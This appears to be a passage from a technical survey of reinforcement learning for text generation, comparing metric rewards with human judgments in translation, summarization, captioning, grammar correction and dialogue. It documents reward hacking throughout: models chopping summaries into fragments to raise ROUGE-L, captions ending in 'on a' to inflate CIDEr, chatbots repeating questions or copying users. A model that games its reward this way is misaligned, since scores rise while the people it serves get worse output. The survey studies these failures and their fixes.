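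Pang and He credit GOLD with reducing exposure bias. When people rated 736 generated questions, the cross-entropy model's ratings dropped for questions longer than 14 words, while GOLD's stayed fairly stable. Pang and He argue that GOLD trains on the model's own distribution of prefixes. Their theory would require this, but the simplified gradient they used takes its prefixes from the references, as they acknowledge. GOLD's ratings may have stayed stable simply because it made fewer early mistakes and so had fewer flawed prefixes to continue.

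GOLD's advantage over the policy gradient also doesn't prove that metrics are useless as rewards. Reinforcement learning is hard to tune, and the policy gradient added about 0.3 points on each task even when applied after GOLD training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test would vary the prefixes and the training signal independently. Training on the model's own prefixes without a metric is the difficult condition to set up, because the reference text does not show which word should follow a flawed prefix.

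A stronger translation model could fill the gap, because it can assign probabilities to the next word after any prefix, correct or not. The four conditions would then be:

| | Signal from a stronger model | Signal from BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference prefixes** | Match its next-word probabilities | Try several next words, complete each translation and reward the word by the average BLEU |
| **The model's own prefixes** | The same, after sampled prefixes | The same, after sampled prefixes |

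In the BLEU conditions with reference prefixes, the model would have to complete each translation to get a score, but training would update only its prediction of the word directly after the prefix. All four versions would start from the same supervised model and receive the same number of updates.

The experiment would need a constant-reward control to measure gains from the updates themselves, and a control with further supervised training and more regularization to test the explanation that Bahdanau and colleagues gave for their results on a small data set. The comparison should cover familiar and unfamiliar domains, greedy decoding and beam search, and at least one measure of quality that did not serve as the reward. Otherwise, models trained to maximize BLEU would have an advantage on BLEU even if their translations were no better.

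Existing work provides parts of this design. *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) showed that cross-entropy training, reward-augmented maximum likelihood, training on noisy data and policy gradients are special cases of one objective. They differ only in the reward function and a few settings, so an experimenter could move between them in small steps. Edunov and colleagues lost most of their gain when they generated the candidates only once, before training. The loss may have occurred because the model no longer saw its current mistakes, but they point out that the model may also learn to tell fixed candidates apart after a single update, after which BLEU would provide no further training signal.

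*Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (2024) compared several of the methods on a small translation data set. MIXER scored 12.04 BLEU, while scheduled sampling scored 11.25, no better than teacher forcing. A word-level method from *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) scored 12.08. Like scheduled sampling, it sometimes replaces a reference word in the prefix with one of the model's own predictions, so it matched MIXER without optimizing BLEU or any other sequence-level metric. It also scored 0.83 points higher than scheduled sampling, although both belong in the same cell of the two-by-two table. The details of how a method uses the model's predictions can therefore matter more than the distinction shown in the table.

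## Human judgments of text trained on BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

Most of the gains described so far were measured with an automatic metric, often the same one used as the reward. Some researchers also asked people to judge whether the text had improved. When a metric rises, people's ratings can rise, stay flat or fall. Shen and colleagues saw both rise when they used minimum risk training for Chinese-English translation.

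Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that fail to improve, or even harm, the quality it was meant to measure. Human ratings that stay flat while the metric rises may be a mild case, or the text may have improved too little for raters to notice. Reward hacking in the strong sense requires ratings to fall while the metric rises.

### Higher BLEU, unchanged ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described a network with eight LSTM layers to encode the source sentence and eight to generate the translation. After cross-entropy training converged, they continued with reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used GLEU as the reward instead. GLEU pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) and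 recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output).

"Police kill the gunman" and its reference "police killed the gunman" each contain ten such sequences, and four match, so the score is 0.4. The missing four-word match lowers the score by 0.1, whereas in unsmoothed BLEU it would reduce the score to zero. The output "the gunman" has perfect precision but a recall of 3/10, so it scores 0.3. Taking the lower of precision and recall penalizes translations that are too short as well as those that are too long.

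The training objective combined this reward with the supervised objective:

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-probability of the references, $\mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward, and $\alpha$ was typically 0.017. The baseline was the average reward of 15 samples.

The table gives results for single models, averaged over eight training runs, and for ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight models. People fluent in both languages rated the French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

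| System | BLEU before | BLEU after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | | |
| English-German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | | |
| English-French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| English-German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | | |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the flat rating. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the ensemble's gain of 0.81 BLEU may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

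The first two are plausible. An older phrase-based system in the same evaluation had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. Between that system and the first ensemble, each BLEU point corresponded to about 0.18 rating points, so a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by only about 0.14. If the difference between the two ensembles' ratings typically varied by 1.5 points from sentence to sentence, the margin of error would be about 0.13, and chance could have hidden most of such an improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning failed to improve the translations for readers, and no evidence that it made them worse.

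A better decoder could also achieve part of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. On the English-French development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with plain beam search. It raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2 when the decoder also corrected for length and penalized translations that omitted parts of the source. Neubig had found a similar overlap between the gains from minimum risk training and those from a simple length bonus.

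For English-French, supervised training took six days, and reinforcement learning added about three more. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because the human evaluation had cast doubt on whether it improved translations or only BLEU scores.

### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a clear case of falling quality. They trained models to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using the self-critical algorithm with ROUGE-L as the reward. One model continued from supervised training with reinforcement learning alone. Another used a mixed loss:

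$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

For 100 articles, five people gave each summary two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well written it was and one for how well it covered the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
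| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but the lowest human ratings. The paper's abstract reports both a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 and better summaries according to human evaluation for "our model", but the ROUGE score comes from the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and the human evaluation result from the one trained with the mixed loss. The mixed-loss model's ratings were only about 0.3 points higher than the cross-entropy model's on each scale.

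One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model trained only with reinforcement learning wrote a summary that began with two good sentences, continued with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with single words like "In" and "And". This summary still had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for cross-entropy and 44.00 for the mixed loss. The mixed model's summary was readable but inaccurate. It said that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the article compared two other drivers over 11 races in different places.

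ROUGE-1 counts single words in any order, so it doesn't penalize broken sentences. ROUGE-L is supposed to reward correct word order, but the version for texts of several sentences doesn't always do so. As Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) define it in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, this version compares each reference sentence with every output sentence and pools the matching words. With the reference "police killed the gunman", the output "the gunman killed police" scores 0.5, because only "the gunman" matches in order. Splitting the same words into "The gunman. Killed. Police." raises the score to 1, because each fragment matches separately. A model trained on this kind of reward can gain by chopping its text into pieces, which may help explain the fragments in the Button summary.

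Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### How far a mixed loss protects the text

Cross-entropy training discourages such fragments because the references contain complete sentences. After "Lewis Hamilton has", a reference continues with a verb, so minimizing the loss raises the verb's probability and lowers the period's. The two continuations receive much more similar ROUGE rewards.

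The supervised part of the loss has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05, self-critical training pushes up the probability of its words about 30 times as hard as cross-entropy pushes up that of the reference's words. But the updates from different samples partly cancel out, while cross-entropy always pushes toward well-formed text.

A mixed loss does not always prevent the problem. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) used one to train a different summarization network, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, a larger drop than Paulus and colleagues had seen without a supervised loss. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. The decline was partly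 visible in ROUGE-2, which was not part of the reward and fell from 17.78 to 16.30.

### Captions that exploit the metric

In image captioning, the SPICE metric agreed well with human judgments but was a bad reward. SPICE converts captions into graphs of the objects they mention, with their properties and relations, and compares the graphs. Liu and colleagues describe it as the only metric at the time that correlated strongly with human ratings. It also ranked human captions above computer-generated ones, whereas the standard metrics scored human captions below those of the winners of a 2015 captioning contest.

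When Liu and colleagues trained a model to maximize SPICE, it wrote long, repetitive captions. One ended "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on", although the photograph showed a fire truck. SPICE does not penalize bad grammar as long as its parser can process the sentence, so training did little to discourage malformed or overlong captions.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric must meet two conditions: captions that people like should score high, and people should like the captions that score high. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. A correlation computed on existing captions can't reveal this failure, because ordinary systems rarely write captions like the one about the bus. Reinforcement learning changes which captions the model writes, and can produce kinds of text on which nobody has compared the metric with human judgment.

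To fix this, they added CIDEr, which depends on matching word sequences and so favors more natural phrasing, and called the sum SPIDEr. For comparison, they trained a second model on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three raters then judged each caption for 492 images. With cross-entropy training, 38 percent of captions were at least "okay", compared with 87 percent of captions written by people.

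Human judges rated both reward-trained models significantly higher than the cross-entropy model, so optimizing even the standard metrics helped. The SPIDEr model beat the other reward-trained model by about 4 percentage points in these judgments, although it scored lower on all the standard metrics.

CIDEr can reward incomplete captions. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) found in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* that 46 percent of the captions from a self-critical model broke off after phrases such as "with a" or "on a". One of them, "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", scored 146.5 on CIDEr, well above the model's average. Such phrases are common in reference captions, so including them can add matches, while finishing them would require choosing a noun that might be wrong.

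Self-critical training raised the simple network's CIDEr from 89.8 to 101.8, but removing the unfinished endings lowered it to 96.1, so nearly half the gain came from words that made the captions worse. The proportion was almost the same for a network with attention. Without the endings, both networks had lower METEOR scores than they did after cross-entropy training.

Rennie and colleagues counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which discourages such endings because no normal reference ends with "on a". Guo and colleagues instead let the model sample only words that completed a three- or four-word sequence occurring at least five times in the training captions. This cut the average number of choices at each step from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the unfinished endings.

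In 1,000 comparisons on 200 images, raters preferred the model restricted to four-word sequences 400 times and the ordinary self-critical model 251 times, and rated the rest equal. The restricted model's CIDEr was lower, at 102.0 compared with 105.7. When a small neural language model determined the permitted words instead, CIDEr reached 105.9 without any unfinished endings, so a high score did not require the unfinished endings that ordinary training had produced.

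A caption can also be fluent, score well and be wrong. Overlap metrics give most of the credit to a caption that differs from the reference in one crucial word. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017), an earlier paper by Pasunuru and Bansal, adds a classifier that estimates whether the reference implies the generated caption:

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if the entailment score is below } \beta \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

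The reward drops by a fixed amount $\lambda$ when a caption contradicts the reference or adds unsupported details, but it still varies with CIDEr. During training, the classifier identified incorrect captions with high CIDEr scores.

### Grammar correction, where ratings and reward agreed

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to correct sentences written by learners of English. Their reward, GLEU, is different from Google's reward of the same name. It resembles BLEU but also penalizes word sequences that the output copies from the learner's sentence and that do not occur in the reference, so a model loses reward if it leaves an error uncorrected.

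The training objective was similar to that of minimum risk training, with 20 samples per sentence. Raters ranked the outputs of several systems for 200 sentences from each data set, and a statistical model converted the rankings into scores.

| | GLEU, development | Human score, development | GLEU, test | Human score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sentence | 38.21 | −1.072 | 40.54 | −0.760 |
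| Cross-entropy | 48.24 | −0.052 | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.82 | 0.169 | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human correction | 55.26 | 1.769 | 62.37 | 1.565 |

On the test set, reinforcement learning closed about 13 percent of the gap between the model trained with cross-entropy and human corrections, whether measured by GLEU or by human judgment. On the development set, it closed 23 percent of the gap in GLEU but only 12 percent in the human score. Sakaguchi and colleagues had used the development set to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflated its GLEU there.

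Grammatical error correction may leave less room for exploiting the metric than summarization does. The learner's sentence already has most of the right words in the right order, so a model has less to gain from fragments or repetition. The evaluation set also has four references per sentence, which makes GLEU a better measure of quality. But the outputs were not always faithful. In one sentence, the reinforcement-trained model changed "fish firming", which probably meant fish farming, to "fish shops".

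### Combining several rewards

A combination of metrics should be harder to exploit if each ignores something different. Pasunuru and Bansal used two rewards for summarization. One is a version of ROUGE-L that gives more weight to words marked as important by a classifier trained on the answers in a reading-comprehension data set. The other uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that the reference summary implies each sentence of the generated summary, then averages these probabilities.

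The entailment reward also had a loophole, because it gave very short sentences misleadingly high scores. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied it by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. This closes the loophole, but lengthening a summary raises its reward if the entailment score stays the same, even when the summary is already longer than the reference.

They alternated between the two rewards from one batch of training examples to the next, so they didn't have to weight them against each other. They also mixed cross-entropy into the loss. ROUGE-L rose from 36.07 with cross-entropy alone to 36.66 with a plain ROUGE reward and 37.10 with the two new rewards. METEOR, which was not part of any reward, rose from 18.27 with cross-entropy alone to 18.93 with the ROUGE reward and 20.02 with the two new rewards.

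People compared 100 of the summaries with those of an earlier supervised system. They preferred the new model 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability, with the rest tied. This shows that a model trained with rewards can be rated well, but not that the new rewards were responsible, because nobody rated the model trained on plain ROUGE.

Scialom and colleagues did include that comparison. They built a reward from questions about the article. To make each question, a program hides a name in one of the article's sentences, and a question-answering model has to supply the name after reading only the summary. One score measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones, and another measures the probability it gives to the correct answers. Neither score requires a reference summary.

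On the summaries from Paulus and colleagues' human evaluation, the probability score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. The reward combined ROUGE-L with both question-answering scores, weighted either equally or to fit the human ratings. Three people rated the new summaries of 50 articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
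|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combination, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combination, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, also trained on the test articles | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summary | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With fitted weights, relevance improved and readability hardly changed. Training on the test articles, without their reference summaries, improved relevance further.

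The comparison with the ROUGE reward may overstate the benefit of the new rewards, however. The models trained on the combinations used $\gamma = 0.5$. In the formula for the mixed loss, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 raises the weight on cross-entropy from 0.0016 to 0.5, so some of the readability may have come from the supervised loss. Scialom and colleagues instead took the lower $\gamma$ as a sign that their reward needed less help from cross-entropy than Paulus and colleagues' had.

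The fitted reward also barely distinguished the two models trained on the combinations, although raters scored their readability a full point apart. Applied to each model's average scores, the fitted formula gives 136.43 for the model trained with equal weights and 136.40 for the one trained with fitted weights.

### Learning the reward from ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, learned the whole reward from human ratings. They used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each with ratings from five people. In this collection, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings was only 0.27. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two of the five summaries of its article. Of the summaries identified as good using ROUGE-L, 61 percent did not meet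 this definition.

Their reward model reads the article and the summary, but no reference, and outputs a number $r$. The most accurate version learned from pairs of summaries of the same article. It treats the probability that people prefer summary $i$ to summary $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

and training raises this probability when summary $i$ has the higher rating. The rank correlation with human ratings rose to 0.51 on summaries held out from training.

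Böhm and colleagues then replaced the ROUGE reward in an existing system, which uses reinforcement learning to train one network to select sentences from the article and only supervised learning to train a second network to rewrite them. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
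| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward lowered ROUGE scores but raised human ratings. Six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences with the ROUGE reward, compared with two with the learned reward. In a separate test, raters gave redundant summaries an average rating of only 1.2.

The drop in redundancy may not come only from the human ratings, because the new version also assigned rewards differently. The original system compared each added sentence with the corresponding sentence of the reference, so a repeated sentence could still earn a reward. The new version rewarded each sentence for how much it improved the whole summary, which gives little credit for repetition. It also stopped adding sentences once the summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. A ROUGE reward with the same two changes might also have reduced redundancy.

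The learned reward was still a rough guide to quality, since 44 percent of the summaries it picked out as good did not meet the raters' standard.

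## Hand-designed rewards for open-domain dialogue

A reference shows roughly what a good output should contain in translation, summarization and captioning, but not in open-domain dialogue (free conversation with no set task), where many sensible replies to the same message share hardly any words. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, using five human replies to each message as references. The chatbot scored 6.05 BLEU, while a sixth human reply scored 3.13. They warn that the higher score does not mean the chatbot's replies are more realistic than a person's. A model trained to write the most likely reply tends toward the middle of the range of possible replies, so its output can overlap more with the references than any one person's reply does.

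Supervised training also works badly with this variety. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", and actual ages ranked much lower. The phrase occurs in only 0.45 percent of the training sentences, but, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out, it is a plausible answer to almost any question, while specific answers split the probability among themselves. Suppose 60 percent of people answer with their age, spread evenly over 60 ages, and 5 percent say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1 percent, so a decoder that searches for the most probable reply picks "I don't know".

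The 2015 paper corrected for this during decoding. A second model predicted the message from the reply, and the system reranked its candidate replies by a weighted sum of both models' log-probabilities. "I don't know" scores poorly under the second model because it could answer so many questions. The sum favors replies with high mutual information, meaning that the message and the reply are good evidence of each other.

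Even so, two copies of such a model soon got stuck when they talked to each other. In one simulation, both kept answering "See you later" with "See you later" until the end. Training on single replies does not discourage a reply that leaves the other speaker with nothing to say.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues rewarded replies partly for their effect on the rest of the conversation. They used self-play, in which two copies of a model take turns replying to each other, starting from a message in the training data. The state is the last two turns, and the action is a whole utterance. The policy is an LSTM that reads the two turns and writes the reply word by word.

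Let $u$ be an agent's previous turn, $v$ the other agent's answer to it, and $a$ the new reply. The reward for ease of answering is high if $a$ is unlikely to draw a dull response:

$$r_{\text{ease}} = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \frac{1}{|s|} \log p_{\text{sup}}(s \mid a)$$

$D$ is a hand-written list of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and $|s|$ is the number of words in response $s$. The probabilities come from the supervised model, not the policy being trained. The reward is 0.69 if each word of the dull responses has a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if each has a probability of 0.1.

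The reward for information flow is high if an agent's consecutive turns differ:

$$r_{\text{flow}} = -\log \cos(h_u, h_a)$$

where $h_u$ and $h_a$ are the vectors that the network computes for the two turns. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and a similarity of 0.3 gives 1.20.

These two rewards alone could favor replies that are ungrammatical or have nothing to do with the message. Semantic coherence guards against this with the mutual-information score from the earlier work:

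$$r_{\text{coh}} = \frac{1}{|a|} \log p_{\text{sup}}(a \mid u, v) + \frac{1}{|v|} \log p_{\text{back}}(v \mid a)$$

The total reward is $0.25\,r_{\text{ease}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{flow}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{coh}}$.

### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues first trained a supervised model on about 80 million pairs from film subtitles. Self-play with this model would have produced mostly dull conversations to learn from, so they added a stage that used mutual information as the only reward and followed MIXER's gradual schedule.

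The last stage was self-play, which needed opening messages that left room for a conversation, unlike "why?". From 10 million messages, Li and colleagues therefore kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". Simulated conversations began with two turns and grew to at most five, with five candidate replies at each turn. Li and colleagues stopped at five turns because the number of conversations grows exponentially with length, and following up every candidate for five turns would produce 3,125 conversations per message.

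The objective is the expected sum of rewards over the conversation. REINFORCE weights every reply by the conversation's total reward, so a reply can become more probable because it led to high rewards later, or because of good turns it did not influence. The credit assignment problem therefore arises between turns as well as between words.

### Longer simulations, but no clear gain in single replies

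The table compares the three stages on 1,000 test messages. A simulated conversation ended when an agent gave a dull response or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80 percent of their words.

| Model | Turns per simulation | Distinct words per 1,000 | Distinct word pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.68 | 6.2 | 15 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 11 | 31 |
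| Self-play with all rewards | 4.48 | 17 | 41 |

The length result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two conditions that ended a conversation are close to what the rewards for ease of answering and information flow penalize. A longer simulation therefore mostly shows that training increased the rewards it optimized, while the diversity measure is less dependent on those rewards.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the self-play model with the mutual-information model. The raters judged 500 replies, separately for general quality and for how easy they were to answer, and 200 simulated five-turn conversations. Three raters judged each reply and each conversation.

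| Judgment | Self-play model better | Mutual-information model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Single replies showed no significant improvement. Li and colleagues had expected this, since the training aimed at long-term reward.

The large gain for whole conversations shows that people noticed a difference, but both speakers in those conversations were copies of the same model. The mutual-information model tends to loop when paired with itself, so much of the preference may come from avoiding loops. A person would usually break such a loop by saying something new.

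A different weakness of the ease-of-answering ratings is that raters earned a bonus if their answers for the same item agreed, according to Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). This may have encouraged them to go by an obvious sign, such as a question mark. None of the experiments involved removing one reward at a time, so it is also unclear which rewards mattered.

### Bad replies that earn high rewards

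A farewell such as "See you later" would score well on ease of answering because it usually draws another goodbye, not "I have no idea", but it still ends the conversation. Li and colleagues did not report this problem in the self-play model, but they did find that it tended to end its replies with a question. Sometimes this helped, as when it answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16, why are you asking?" In another case, it replied to "What's your full name?" with only "What's yours?", leaving the question unanswered.

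A reward that keeps rising with the number of questions would push a chatbot past the point where people find it most engaging. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) varied how often a chatbot asked questions, without using reinforcement learning. People chatted with each version for six turns. They rated the chatbot most engaging when 65.7 percent of its replies contained a question, and less engaging when nearly all did. In human conversations, 28.8 percent of replies contained a question. The most engaging rate may be lower in ordinary conversation, because these participants had instructions to get to know each other.

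An agent could maximize information flow by changing the subject at every turn, or by rotating through a few unrelated sentences. Li and colleagues observed both problems to some degree. Their model sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, and in one simulation the agents kept asking each other's name and age, answering "Daniel" and "Twelve" every time. This cycle probably scores fairly well on all three rewards, because the questions are easy to answer, the answers fit, and no agent says the same thing twice in a row. The policy could not learn to recognize the cycle because its input covered only the last two turns.

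A model can exploit the backward half of the semantic coherence reward by copying the user's message, because a message is easy to predict from a copy of itself. The 2016 paper does not report copying, but when Zhang and colleagues used a policy gradient to train DialoGPT on the backward probability alone, the model learned to repeat the user's message while the reward on validation data rose steadily. They contrasted this with training on recurrent networks and suspected that the greater capacity of transformers was the cause.

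The other rewards in the 2016 system offer some protection against copying. If two agents echo each other, each soon repeats its own previous turn, and the reward for information flow falls to zero. But this works only in self-play. A chatbot that echoed a person would not repeat itself, because the person says something different each time.

Relevance can also be a poor target even when replies aren't outright copies. See and colleagues tried several settings that made replies more similar in meaning to the user's last message, and none improved the ratings. The strongest setting could produce lists of related words, such as "espresso, latte, tea, etc." In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) later found that learned scores could be exploited in similar ways, with chatbots trained to maximize them copying the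 conversation or settling on one fixed reply.

Li and colleagues thought the fundamental problem with their approach was that hand-written rewards can't cover everything that makes a good conversation. They wrote that the rewards would ideally come from people, but the dissertation explains that this was too costly. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) therefore used a classifier trained to tell human from generated dialogue. Raters preferred the new system's single replies to those of the mutual-information model by 62 to 18 percent. The classifier may not account for all of the improvement over the 2016 result, because the new system also filtered short replies out of the training data and penalized repeated words during decoding.

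### Rewarding decisions about whole utterances

Another response was to keep hand-written rewards but use them to train only part of the system. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) used one network to choose among seven dialogue acts, such as asking about the current topic or making a statement that changes it, and another to write the reply. The reward was 0.67 times the expected length of the conversation plus 0.33 times the expected relevance of the replies. Reinforcement learning trained only the network that chose the act, partly to keep the replies from drifting away from human language. The policy could still learn to change the topic at the wrong moment, but not to write gibberish. Xu and colleagues report longer conversations in simulation and with people.

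*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) rewarded each reply according to the predicted sentiment of the user's next message. Raters found its replies more empathetic, relevant and fluent than those of other models.

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, trained both levels at once. Their network first draws a random vector $z$ that represents the whole utterance, then writes the words $a$ based on it. The loss applies REINFORCE to both choices:

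$$L = -R\,\big(\alpha \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \beta \log p_\theta(a \mid z, x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $R$ is the sum of later rewards, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each level. The model talked to a fixed copy of itself for seven utterances, because longer simulations tended to go off topic.

The model gained reward for positive sentiment, for questions and for similarity in meaning to the other speaker's message. It lost reward for toxic language and for repeating words from its own earlier turns. Li and colleagues' system checked for repetition only against the single previous turn.

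In the first of two studies, people chatted with models that were each trained on a single reward. They chatted for at least three turns and then rated the conversation from 1 to 7. The table compares the hierarchical method with REINFORCE on words alone.

| Reward | Quality, words only | Quality, hierarchical | Chat length, words only | Chat length, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.71 | 2.51 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
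| Sentiment | 2.80 | 2.72 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Low toxicity | 2.71 | 2.76 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Low repetition | 2.74 | 3.00 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Questions | 2.39 | 3.27 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

The question reward, given to replies that contained a question word and a question mark, produced both the best and the worst chatbot. Word-level REINFORCE quickly learned to ask the same question over and over. It earned more reward than the hierarchical model but received much lower ratings.

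The second study combined all five rewards, with half the weight on avoiding repetition and a quarter on asking questions. Saleh and colleagues expected the combination to be harder to exploit because the rewards sometimes conflict. The total score is the sum of the ratings for quality, fluency, diversity and how well the replies responded to the user.

| Training | Quality | Diversity | Total of four ratings | Chat length |
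|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.84 | 4.43 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| REINFORCE on words | 2.89 | 3.67 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Hierarchical | 2.91 | 4.26 | 14.49 | 12.84 |

Applying REINFORCE to words lowered the total, mainly because the replies became less varied. The hierarchical method raised it by 0.22 on a scale from 4 to 28, too little to establish that people preferred its conversations. Hand-written rewards were more clearly useful for changing specific behavior. For example, training against toxicity cut the share of replies with swear words from 1.5 percent to less than 0.5 percent.

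Saleh and colleagues also took the longer chats as a sign that users were more engaged. But in their first study, the chatbot that kept repeating one question had the longest chats and the lowest quality rating.

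## Learning dialogue from users' implicit reactions

Most hand-designed dialogue rewards score the chatbot's text. An implicit reward instead comes from how the user responds, for example by laughing, writing a long and cheerful reply, or leaving. Users don't have to rate anything, so every conversation provides some training signal.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They computed several rewards from this log:

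- Sentiment: a program trained on tweets predicted which emojis would fit the user's reply, and a weighted sum turned the prediction into a score. A related reward checked whether the most positive moment of the conversation came after the most negative one.
- Laughter: the number of times "ha" occurred in the user's reply.
- Engagement: the number of words in the user's reply and the number of turns in the conversation.
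- Similarity: how close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the user's message.
- Questions: half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

The total was a weighted sum with roughly equal weights. The chatbot can earn the question reward whatever the user does.

### Learning from a fixed log

Jaques and her colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, training new chatbots on this log alone. Researchers can test a chatbot trained offline before releasing it, whereas one that learns live from strangers can pick up abusive language. They can also rescore the same log with a new reward. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that live training would be tedious for people because the chatbot would write mostly nonsense at first.

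REINFORCE needs outputs sampled from the model in training, but other models had written the replies in the log. The 2019 study therefore used Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of each possible next word, much like the critic in actor-critic training. The training target resembles the critic's, but it uses the highest predicted value of any next word instead of the average:

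$$q_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q'(a;\, s_{t+1})$$

The reward $r_t$ and the slow copy $Q'$ are defined as before, and $s_{t+1}$ is the conversation up to and including the current word. The factor $\gamma$, here 0.5, gives later rewards less weight.

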